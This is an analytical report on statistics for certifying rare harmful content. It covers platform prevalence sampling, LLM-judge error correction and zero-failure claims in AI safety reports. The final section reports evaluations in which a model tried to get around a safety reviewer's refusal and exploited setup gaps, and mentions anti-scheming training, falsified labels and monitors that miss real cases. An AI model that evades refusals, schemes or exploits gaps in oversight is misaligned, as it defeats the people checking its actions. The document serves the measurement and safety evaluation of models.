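The 80% sensitivity is hard to justify because the model has to reach it on documents that the filter missed, which are probably harder to recognise than the average dangerous document. If the model and the filter rely on the same technical vocabulary, the model may miss nearly all of them. Measuring its sensitivity requires harmful documents that got past the filter, and a clean elusion test doesn't provide any.

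## How online platforms measure rare policy violations

Platforms such as Pinterest and Facebook remove the posts that their classifiers score as almost certain violations, then estimate how many they missed. Because a random sample of the remaining posts would contain few violations or none, the platforms also use the classifier to choose which posts a person or a language model should label. This can make an estimate of prevalence much more precise for the same number of labels. But a certificate requires an upper limit on prevalence that holds even if most violations are among the posts least likely to be sampled, and this method doesn't necessarily lower that limit.

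Platforms usually measure views instead of posts. Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that a violating post could have a million views or none, so the company estimates the share of views that went to violating content. The batch is all the views in a period, and each view is an item. This suits harm that comes from exposure. But a violating post with no views doesn't count toward prevalence, even though it could still end up in a training corpus scraped from the site.

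### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. For each post that someone viewed that day, Pinterest knows the number of views, C, and has a risk score, s, from its moderation classifiers. The system gives the post a weight

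w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

and draws posts with probability p, which is the post's weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and the score affect the draw. If both are 1, doubling a post's views or its score roughly doubles its chance of selection. The small positive number ε gives even a post with a score near zero some chance.

A language model then labels each sampled post. It receives the post's images and title, along with a policy description reviewed by Pinterest's experts, and returns a label with a short reason. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the model has to perform well enough on a set of expert-labelled posts. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team repeats the comparison with expert labels on new posts. A companion paper, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework* (2026), describes these checks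 and how to compare the cost and performance of different language models.

High-scoring posts are overrepresented in the sample, so the system weights each label by one over the post's selection probability. With m draws, and y = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

θ = Σ(C × y / p) / Σ(C / p),

where both sums run over the sampled posts. Suppose two violating posts have 1,000 views each, but one has a chance of 1 in 10,000 on each draw and the other 1 in a million. The second counts 100 times as much when it turns up, but it turns up only a hundredth as often.

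The same cancellation happens for every post. A draw selects a given post with probability p and adds C × y / p to the upper sum, so the post contributes p × (C × y / p) = C × y on average. Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. Dividing one estimated total by another introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

To calculate the margin of error, let r = C × (y − θ) / p for each sampled post, and let X be the average of C / p, which estimates the total number of views. The variance of θ is approximately

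Σr² / (m × (m − 1) × X²),

and the 95% interval is θ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that.

### Poor scores and wrong labels

Since p cancels, a poor classifier doesn't bias the estimate as long as every violating post has a known, nonzero chance of selection, but it makes the estimate less precise. If violating posts have low scores, the sample rarely includes one, and the estimate jumps when it does. A violating post adds C²/p to the variance of a single draw, so cutting p to a tenth makes that term ten times as large.

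Pinterest's engineers simulated this with 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of them violations. Moderate deterioration of the score widened the intervals by 27% and severe deterioration widened them by 63%, but the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

Relying too heavily on a good score can also make the estimate less precise. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the simulated sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Narrowing it that much at γ = 0 would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising γ to 4 increased the share to 20%, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scored posts with very large weights dominated the result.

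Wrong labels, by contrast, bias the estimate, because the cancellation leaves C × y whether or not y is correct. Labelling more posts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the language model catches 90% of violations but also flags 0.1% of harmless posts. The estimate will settle at about 0.19%, nearly twice the true value. Dobi and colleagues describe an optional correction based on measured error rates, but in production they prefer to monitor those rates and keep the main figure simple.

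### What Pinterest discloses

Compared with sampling by views alone, using the score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Finding more violations doesn't always improve precision, as the simulation with γ = 4 shows. The language model labels about 100 times as many posts as human reviewers could and lowers the cost per label by about 95%. Its F1 score was within about 0.5% of the human reviewers', and its accuracy was within about 3.2%.

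Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, and it reports the quality of its labels only relative to human reviewers. Outsiders can check the method on simulated data, but they can't work out an upper limit on the prevalence of violations for any policy without the withheld figures and the language model's false positive rate.

The system is designed mainly to detect changes. In one policy area with 10,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a 5% change in prevalence from one week to the next. By its engineers' formula, that requires at least about 800 violations in each day's sample. The system tracks content that appears hundreds of times a day in the sample well, but that precision is little evidence of how well it measures harms that the sample almost never contains.

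### Measuring sensitivity under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has since standardised these reports, with data collection from 1 July 2025 and the first reports in the new format due in early 2026.

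Accuracy in the literal sense, the share of correct decisions, is nearly useless for rare violations. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) showed this in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* with 1.7 million comments from news sites. Of these, 5.9% were toxic, so a filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate. They built a filter from ten keywords that was almost 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

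They argue that platforms should report precision and sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, a platform has to sample the comments still visible, as in an elusion test. In the keyword experiment, 4.1% of the comments that got through were toxic. By the standard formula, estimating that share to within a fifth of its value would require labeling about 2,250 randomly sampled comments.

Wei and colleagues reduced this number by up to half with stratified sampling. They sorted the comments by a classifier's score into bins of equal size and labelled a small pilot sample from each. They then allocated the labels roughly in proportion to N × √(q(1 − q)), where N is the number of comments in a bin and q is the share that are toxic. A bin where nearly everything is harmless therefore gets few labels. The final estimate weights each bin's result by the bin's size, so a poor classifier makes the method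 less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate.

They also tried the method on Reddit comments from December 2022, looking for personal attacks in six communities. They labelled 400 visible comments from each and assumed that every comment moderators had removed was a personal attack. The sensitivity figures are therefore maximums:

| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Sensitivity, at most | Labels saved by stratifying |
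|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% | 26% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% | 33% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% | 42% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% | 33% |

The saving persisted even though the classifier was trained on a different Reddit community. The sensitivity figures are much less reliable, especially for r/legaladvice, where moderators remove many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of the removed comments there were personal attacks, the sensitivity would be about 34% instead of 84%.

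The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. The estimate for r/legaladvice is based on six personal attacks among 400 comments, which would ordinarily give a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%, but Wei and colleagues report 1.25% to 1.75%. Stratification can't explain the difference, since they calculate that even a stratified sample would need about 5,000 labels to get within 20% of the true value. With the wider interval, the maximum sensitivity for r/legaladvice could be between about 70% and 93%, compared with the published 81% to 86%.

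### When the sample contains no violations

Some violations are so rare that even a well-chosen sample contains none. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Facebook. Each policy got about 1,000 labels a day, but prevalence could be as low as one in 100,000, so on many days none of the labelled posts was a violation. For such policies, Facebook gave regulators an upper limit on prevalence instead of an estimate.

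It previously calculated that limit by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled posts and measures how much the estimate varies. If the labelled posts include no violations, neither do the resamples, so the upper limit is zero. Torabi and colleagues replaced this with Bayesian methods. The simpler one divides the posts into buckets by score and starts with a weak assumption about the prevalence in each, so a bucket where no violations were found still has an upper limit above zero. In a simulated policy with a prevalence of 0.03% and more than 20,000 labels, the new upper limits fell below the true prevalence about as often as intended, 2.5% of the time.

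That result depends on where the violations are. The simulation placed them using a curve, fitted to historical data, that related classifier scores to the chance of a violation. With five buckets, if none of the n labels in a bucket is a violation, the starting assumption implies an upper limit of about 1.5/n on that bucket's violation rate, while the zero-finding formula gives 3.7/n at the same confidence. The 1.5/n limit may be reasonable for routine reporting on a familiar policy, but it is harder to defend as a certificate against a new kind of violation that the classifier scores as harmless.

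Meta still gives only upper limits for very rare violations. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or at most 4 views in 10,000. The company warns that small changes in such a limit between reports may not reflect a real change in prevalence.

A commercial counting service handles an empty sample similarly. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how many of a customer's records match a plain-language description. It scores up to 1,000 random records with a fast classifier, converts each score into the probability that a slower language model would classify the record as a match, and multiplies the average probability by the total number of records. Nobody labels records at query time, so errors in these probabilities directly affect the estimate. For customers whose data wasn't used to fit the system, estimates were about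 15% too high in total. The service widens its intervals to allow for such errors, and its nominal 90% intervals contained the language model's count 92% of the time. The evaluation doesn't measure how often a person would agree with the language model.

If no sampled record scores above a cut-off, the service estimates zero matches, with an upper limit of 1% or 2.303/n, whichever is higher. The formula 2.303/n is the zero-finding bound at 90% confidence. For 50,000 records and a full sample of 1,000, the formula alone would give a limit of 115 matches, but the 1% minimum raises it to 500, which the customer can see as "fewer than 500". The minimum is useful because the classifier also misses matches. Across the main evaluation, the language model accepted 0.42% of the records that scored below the cut-off, which is above the 0.23% limit the formula gives when no record in a sample of 1,000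 scores above it.

In one set of tests, this rule applied to seven queries whose true counts ranged from 2 to 71. The estimate of zero was wrong for all seven, but the true count never exceeded the upper limit.

### A better estimate with a weaker limit

Suppose a platform has 100 million posts, 10,000 of them harmful. A classifier places 9,000 of the harmful posts in the top-scored 1% and 1,000 among the other 99 million. The platform can afford 10,000 labels, and all of them are correct. It can draw them at random from the whole batch, or take 5,000 from each group. A typical result of each plan looks like this:

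| | Random sample | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts found | 1 | 45 in the top group, none in the rest |
| Estimated total | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Standard error of the method | about 10,000 | about 4,600 |
| 95% upper limit | about 47,000 | about 71,000 |

The split sample's standard error is less than half the random sample's, so the random sample would need more than four times as many labels to give as precise an estimate. However, the split sample's upper limit is higher than the random sample's.

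Most of that limit comes from the 99 million posts outside the top group. Finding no harmful posts in a sample of 5,000 of them gives an upper bound of about 0.06%, or about 59,000 posts. The 45 harmful posts found in the top group put the limit there at about 12,000. Even if the platform knew that the top group contained exactly 9,000 harmful posts, the total could still be 68,000. A random sample would have included about 9,900 low-scored posts instead of 5,000, so score-guided sampling roughly doubles the limit for those posts.

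For a strict 95% certificate, each of the two limits can have only a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the total to about 85,000.

The usual margin of error would not reveal this problem. Because the sample from the rest contains no harmful posts, the variance formula sets that group's contribution to exactly zero, and the 95% interval for the total is about 6,400 to 11,600. If the rest contained 30,000 harmful posts, bringing the true total to 39,000, a sample of 5,000 would miss them all 22% of the time, and the platform could report the same interval.

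Labelling errors would distort the estimate even more in this group. Each labelled post from it represents 19,800 posts, so a labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless post in 1,000 would raise the estimated number of harmful posts by about 99,000.

The platform could lower the upper limit by moving labels from the top group to the rest. The split that minimises the standard error, about 2,300 labels in the top group and 7,700 in the rest, typically gives a limit of about 52,000. With 1,000 in the top group and 9,000 in the rest, the limit falls to about 49,000, which is still no better than the limit from the random sample with one hit.

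The classifier helps more if the platform deletes the whole top group. The platform can then use all 10,000 labels on a sample of the remaining posts. If that sample contains no harmful posts, the platform can set an upper limit of about 30,000 on the number that remain. But the deletion would also remove about 991,000 harmless posts.

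## Model outputs graded by another model

Before releasing a language model, a developer may collect thousands of its outputs and have a second language model, the judge, mark each one as harmless or harmful. The batch passes or fails based on these verdicts. Pinterest also has a language model label its sampled posts, but mainly to follow changes from week to week. A steady bias matters little for that purpose, but much more when the result has to fall below a fixed limit.

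Feng, Shen and colleagues observe in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) that evaluators mostly treat a judge model's verdicts as correct. The developer can do better by measuring the judge's mistakes and correcting for them, or by having people check everything the judge flags. Correction works well when failures are common but very badly when they are rare.

### Correcting the flagged rate

A judge flags outputs from two groups. If p is the prevalence of harmful outputs, TPR the judge's sensitivity and FPR its false positive rate, then harmful outputs that the judge catches make up p × TPR of the batch, and harmless outputs that it wrongly flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. Adding these gives

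flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If it flags 22% of a batch, the corrected share of bad outputs is (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 15%, so the raw figure was 7 percentage points too high.

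The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. If the true false positive rate were 12%, the same flagged rate would mean a prevalence of 12.8%. If a judge flags good and bad outputs at the same rate, TPR − FPR is zero and its verdicts contain no information about prevalence.

### A test that allows for the judge's mistakes

Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The test has roughly a 5% chance of passing a model whose true failure rate equals the limit α, and a smaller chance if the rate is higher. People and the judge both label the same small random sample of outputs, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR. The judge alone then labels a much larger random sample.

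Instead of correcting the flagged rate, the test shifts the limit. A model that fails exactly α of the time should have a flagged rate of

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

To pass, the model's flagged rate has to be below α′ by a margin of

1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀].

Here n_J is the number of outputs in the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of outputs in the small sample that people judged bad and good. The three terms account for sampling error in the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, in that order.

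The paper's main illustration uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose people find 20 bad outputs among the 100, and the judge flags 18 of those and 8 of the 80 good ones. The judge's estimated true and false positive rates are then 90% and 10%, so α′ is 30%. The margin is 5 percentage points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of the large sample. After correcting for the judge's errors, this means an estimated failure rate below 18.7%.

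Almost all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Uncertainty about the false positive rate accounts for 68% of the variance and uncertainty about the sensitivity for 30%. Sampling error in the 10,000 verdicts accounts for only 2%, so collecting more verdicts would barely reduce the margin. If the developer knew both error rates exactly, the model could pass with an estimated failure rate of up to 24.1%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap".

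More human labels narrow the gap, and so does assuming a range for the error rates in advance, such as a sensitivity above 80%. In simulations, assuming a range helped most with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the assumed range is wrong, the test can pass bad models more than 5% of the time.

### When the judge is better than human labels alone

The developer could also ignore the judge and use only the 100 human labels. With a limit of 25%, the model would pass if people found 17 or fewer bad outputs. Feng and colleagues show that, for large samples, the judge improves a good model's chance of passing only if

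(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

At a limit of 25%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate meets this condition if the model's true failure rate is 20%, but not if it is 10%. A judge with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate meets it in both cases. A safer model needs a better judge because a sample of its outputs contains fewer bad ones for measuring sensitivity, and false positives make up more of what the judge flags. The safer model is still more likely to pass under either test, but its lower failure rate helps more in the test with human labels than in the test with the judge.

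The experiments tested small language models that classify online comments as toxic or hateful, using two datasets, Jigsaw and Hate Speech, and counted each misclassification as a failure. On a third dataset, SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe answer from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. The judges were open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Over 1,000 repetitions with new samples, every method kept wrong passes to about 5%. When the judge was reliable, the judge-based test rejected considerably fewer good models than a test using human labels alone. In a simulation where the judge had 95% sensitivity, that advantage was gone by the time its false positive rate reached 50%.

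On Jigsaw, the team combined two judges and counted a failure only if both reported one. They say this lowered the false positive rate and raised sensitivity. Requiring agreement can lower the false positive rate, but it can't raise sensitivity, because two judges can't jointly flag more failures than either does alone. The higher sensitivity must have another cause, such as a difference between the prompts.

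In one example, a small human-labelled sample led the test to pass a classifier that was wrong on 41% of tweets, well above the limit of 30%. On the 25 tweets that people had labelled, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's mistakes but also 9 of its 17 correct answers. The estimated false positive rate was therefore 53%, which put the threshold α′ at 67%. The judge flagged only 45% of the large sample, so the classifier passed. If the judge's sensitivity really was close to 100%, a flagged rate of 45% implies a false positive rate of only about 6%, so the small sample had greatly overstated that rate and made the threshold too high.

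Human labels alone can fail in the same way. Another sample of 25 tweets happened to contain only 3 of the classifier's mistakes, so the direct test passed the classifier. The judge-based test correctly rejected it.

### Prediction-powered inference

A related method corrects the judge's total without estimating its sensitivity or false positive rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a few true labels. For a judge, the estimate is

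average verdict on the large sample + average of (human label − verdict) on the small sample.

Suppose the judge flags 22% of 10,000 outputs. In a separate sample of 100, people find 14 bad outputs and the judge flags 21. The judge overcounted by 7 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for the batch is 22% − 7% = 15%. The method makes no assumption about how the judge works, but the human-labelled outputs have to be a random sample from the same batch.

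The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how often people and the judge disagree. The judge improves precision if they disagree less often than the model fails, but can reduce it if they disagree more often. *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that the original method can give wider intervals than human labels alone. Its version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight calculated from the data. When the verdicts are nearly useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

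In experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered methods usually passed more good models than the researchers' own test did, especially with poor judges. None did as well as a test that used the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues defend their test as a diagnostic tool that helps in choosing a judge, because separate error rates show whether a judge misses failures or raises false alarms. When failures are common, prediction-powered inference looks like the better choice for deciding whether a model passes.

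PPI++ is a poor choice when failures are very rare. If none of the 100 human-labelled outputs are bad, Feng and colleagues' formula sets the weight, the estimate and the margin of error all to zero, so the model passes any limit, even one in a million. Facebook's old bootstrap limits failed for the same reason. Feng and colleagues' own test can't be run in this case, because there are no bad outputs from which to estimate sensitivity. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial limits as a future improvement.

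### One harmful output in 10,000

Better formulas would prevent such false passes, but they wouldn't make the correction practical. Suppose a developer wants to certify that fewer than one output in 10,000 is harmful, using a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The test would have to distinguish a completely clean batch, in which the judge flags 1% of outputs, from a batch at the limit, in which it flags 1.0089%.

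Assume that the judge labels an unlimited number of outputs and that the developer knows its sensitivity exactly. The false positive rate still has to come from outputs that people have confirmed as harmless. For a clean batch to have even odds of passing, the margin from this one source can't exceed 0.0089 percentage points:

1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / n₀) = 0.000089.

This gives n₀ ≈ 3.4 million human-labelled harmless outputs. To pass a clean batch 95% of the time, the developer would need about 13.5 million.

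Without the judge, people could read 30,000 random outputs. If they found nothing harmful, the zero-finding bound would put the prevalence below one in 10,000. Using the judge in this way takes more than 100 times as much human work.

Prediction-powered inference does little better. With the judge at full weight, it needs about 2.7 million human labels for a 50% chance of success. With the best possible weight, the judge reduces the variance by only 0.8% compared with human labels alone.

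These figures also assume that the false positive rate is the same in the labelled outputs and in the batch. Suppose it is 1.1% in the labelled outputs, perhaps because they contain more medical questions, but 1% in the batch. If 10 in 10,000 outputs in the batch are harmful, the judge flags 1.089% of the batch. This is below the 1.1% expected from false positives alone, so a batch with ten times the permitted number of harmful outputs appears clean. More labels from the same source can't correct the mismatch.

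### The smallest share that a weak signal can reveal

The same arithmetic limits audits in other fields. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies contamination, which occurs when a model has seen some of a benchmark's test questions during training. An outside auditor usually can't search the training data to confirm suspicions about individual questions, and so has to look for a small shift in the average of some score, such as how well the model predicts each question's text.

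They measure the strength of the signal, e, as the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. With m questions, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable share is about

2.486 / (e × √m).

| Strength of the signal, e | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
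| 0.1 | not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 25% | 7.9% | 3.5% |

The smallest detectable share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a share ten times smaller takes 100 times as many questions. When people can confirm each finding, as with the zero-finding bound, it takes only ten times as many.

A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate gives a much stronger signal than any in the table, with e = 0.89 / √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 8.9. But by the same formula, detecting a prevalence of one in 10,000 would take about 7.7 million verdicts, even if the developer knew the false positive rate exactly.

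Shihab and colleagues found that their formula underestimated the sample size needed for small audits. They trained small models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, on half of a text collection and tried to detect that half. In all nine settings that passed their validity checks, the formula's sample size gave a chance of detection between 1% and 74%, below the intended 80%. Simulating the actual test on the calibration data worked better, with a chance of detection between about 79% and 92% in the eight settings where this method recommended a sample size.

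They also derived a certified lower limit on the contaminated share. In audits of 512 items, that limit never rose above zero. Certifying a share of 10% to 20% would have taken between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each comparison group. A lower limit of zero isn't evidence that a benchmark is clean, because a small audit returns it for contaminated benchmarks too.

### Having people check every flag

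A developer who can read the model's outputs can have people check every output the judge flags, instead of relying on an average. False positives then add to the reading but don't affect the result, so the developer doesn't need to know the false positive rate.

If the judge's sensitivity is at least 90%, screening about 33,300 random outputs is enough to support a limit of one harmful output in 10,000, provided that people check the flagged outputs and find none harmful. The judge would flag about 333 outputs, whereas people would have to label 30,000 without it. The judge therefore reduces the human work by a factor of 90, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. The factor is the same for stricter limits. For a limit of one in a million, people would check about 33,300 flagged outputs instead of reading three million.

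The developer still has to show that the sensitivity is at least 90%. If it were lower, the chance of catching 29 known harmful examples in a row would be less than 0.9^29, or 4.7%. A judge that catches all 29 therefore supports the claim at 95% confidence. If it misses one, the developer needs 46 examples in total. The developer can also claim a lower sensitivity and screen more outputs:

| Minimum sensitivity | Known examples, all caught | Outputs to screen | Flags to check |
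|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 59,900 | 599 |
| 80% | 14 | 37,400 | 374 |
| 90% | 29 | 33,300 | 333 |
| 95% | 59 | 31,500 | 315 |
| 99% | 299 | 30,300 | 303 |

Finding realistic harmful examples is often harder than checking flagged outputs, so a modest claim is usually better. Raising the claim from 90% to 99% requires 270 more examples and reduces the number of checks by only 30.

Each row allows a 5% chance of error for the sensitivity and another 5% for the sample. At 90% sensitivity, halving both to reach 95% confidence overall requires 36 examples, about 41,000 screened outputs and 410 checks.

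A plan that permits no confirmed harmful outputs also rejects many good batches. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, which is a tenth of the limit, the plan with 33,300 outputs passes the batch only about 74% of the time. A plan that permits one confirmed harmful output needs about 52,700 screened outputs and 527 checks but passes the same batch about 92% of the time.

Checkers may also miss real cases, especially if they come to expect false alarms. If real cases occur at the limit of one in 10,000 outputs, only about one flag in 112 is real. Mixing some of the known harmful examples into the flagged outputs, without telling the checkers which they are, would measure the combined sensitivity of the judge and the checkers.

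### Do the known examples resemble the harm in the batch?

The certificate now depends on 29 examples. A developer might take them from past incidents, published attack prompts or a model without the usual refusals. None of these sources gives a random sample of the harmful outputs in the batch, and a nearly clean batch contains almost no harmful outputs to compare the examples with.

The measured sensitivity applies only to the mix of harm in the examples, as with the classifier that caught far more harm in English than in other languages. If all 29 examples are instructions for making weapons, they don't show how well the judge catches outputs that encourage self-harm. Using 29 separate examples for each type of harm would probably reveal if the judge is weak on one of them, but only for types someone thought to include.

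Shihab and colleagues had a similar problem, because they calibrated their detectors on questions that they knew the model had or hadn't seen. In one experiment, they trained a small model on benchmark questions in different forms. The score shifted by 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with shuffled words. They found no shift when the model had seen only the answers. By their formula, an auditor who calibrated on exact copies would need about twice as many questions as planned to detect paraphrases, and no number of questions would be enough to detect training on the answers alone. The comparison is rough because the paraphrase group had fewer training examples.

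One of their validity checks can be adapted to a judge. They train a classifier to separate the two calibration groups using only the text, with no information about the model's behaviour. If it succeeds, the groups differ in ways unrelated to what the detector is supposed to measure. In six early tests, this classifier scored about 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The seen and unseen texts had come from different sources, so a detector could have separated them by subject or style.

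A developer could check whether the known harmful examples differ from the batch in length, language or format. If the examples are all short English answers and half the batch is long agent transcripts, the judge's measured sensitivity probably doesn't apply to the transcripts. Even a match on all three doesn't prove that the judge will recognise the harm in the batch.

In one setting, calibration failed even though the texts had passed the main version of the check. The detector that looked best on the calibration data was expected to have an 80% chance of detection with 22 items, but on new data its chance was 1%. A stricter version of the check would have excluded this setting, and the simulation method did not produce a recommended sample size for it.

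The 29 examples must also be new to the judge and must not be rewordings of one request. Feng and colleagues warn against choosing a judge with the same data that later measures its error rates. If a developer tries ten prompts that each give a sensitivity just under 90%, and their misses are independent, there is about a 38% chance that at least one prompt catches all 29 examples. When reuse is unavoidable, Feng and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error, in this case by ten, which raises the requirement to 51 examples.

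The best examples are harmful outputs found without using the judge, for instance through user complaints or by reading outputs at random. An elusion test on the outputs that the judge did not flag can also find some, but rarely at this prevalence. If the judge misses an entire type of harm that makes up one in 10,000 of the unflagged outputs, a sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including a case.

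## Safety tests that find no failures, and estimates of rarer ones

After grading a model's test outputs, a developer usually either publishes the share that a monitor flagged or states that some number of runs (complete attempts at a task) contained no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives examples of both. OpenAI tested its model o1 on 100,000 synthetic prompts, and a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals).

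The o1 figure is the share that the monitor flagged, so it includes false alarms and leaves out the cases the monitor missed. With no failures in 2,800 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.11%, or one failure in about 930 runs.

### Zeros in a system card

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many tests in which Astra, the company's flagship model, had a failure rate of zero. One test involved Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands from a coding agent. Each run began just after Auto-review had refused a request. Astra did not try to get around the refusal in any run. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried in 5% of runs and exploited gaps in the setup in 0.3%.

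The text of the card doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't calculate a definite upper limit on Astra's failure rate from its zero failures. Sol must have had at least 286 runs for its failure rate to round to 0.3%. If Astra had as many runs as Sol, the upper limit on its failure rate would be at most about 1%.

For other tests, OpenAI does state a number. Several of them involve dots, which are always-on agents built on Astra:

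| Test with no failures | Size of the test | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe misbehaviour flags in simulated coding work | 54,218 tasks | 0.0055% |
| Falsified data labels, after an explanation of the harm | 20,000 runs | 0.015% |
| Malicious emails sent to dots in bulk | 16,600 emails in 100 runs | 0.018% per email, 3% per run |
| Malicious emails refined after each attempt | 2,638 attempts in 100 chains | 0.11% per attempt, 3% per chain |
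| Misleading hints to dots | 151 tasks | 2% |
| Permission changes in the middle of a task | 17 cases | 16% |

OpenAI reports the result for misleading hints as 0.00%. The test had only 151 tasks, so the true rate could still be one in 50, and the two decimal places greatly overstate the test's precision.

The lowest limit in the table applies to how often the monitor flags the model, not how often the model misbehaves. Outside synthetic tests, the monitor's top severity level has produced only false alarms, so nobody knows how well it detects real cases. If it caught half of them, the limit would double to 0.011%. At the next level down, the same tasks produced 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. These counts are more useful evidence than the absence of top-level flags because they compare two models on identical work.

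OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to warn that observing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. AI developers' reports from before Astra also left out details. In a preliminary review of nine of them, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials.

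### What counts as one trial

Each of the two email tests has two limits, depending on what counts as one trial. In the bulk test, every run delivered 500 emails to one agent, 166 of them attacks. An agent that becomes suspicious after the first few attacks may reject all the others for the same reason, so the cautious choice is to count runs rather than attacks, as with clusters of web pages. This raises the limit from 0.018% to 3%. Kaur also applies this rule to human testers, so a hundred probes from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial.

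Repeated runs of a single prompt raise a similar problem. Language models choose their words partly at random, so developers often run each prompt several times. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. A test of 3,000 different prompts would almost certainly find a failure. A test that runs 100 prompts 30 times each has the same number of runs, but it would find no failures 37% of the time. The extra runs help only if failures vary from one run of a prompt to the next. If the model had a 1% chance of failing on every run of every prompt, repeats would be as informative as new prompts. Developers can't tell from a clean result which kind of model they have.

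Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all. It counted four prompts with a harmful response, a rate of 1.2% per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from these figures. About half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were bad, so failures clustered by prompt. Publishing the correlation between responses to the same prompt would let readers calculate the design effect.

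### Why a clean result means less for rarer harms

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, asks how far a clean test should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities. In one, the model produces harmful output at rate p, and in the other at half that rate. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

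This is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is worse divided by its probability if the model is better. A ratio of 1 means that the test changed nothing. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For someone who starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, a clean AdvBench result has these effects:

| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it passes cleanly | Belief afterwards that the model is the worse one | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
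|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 4,602 |
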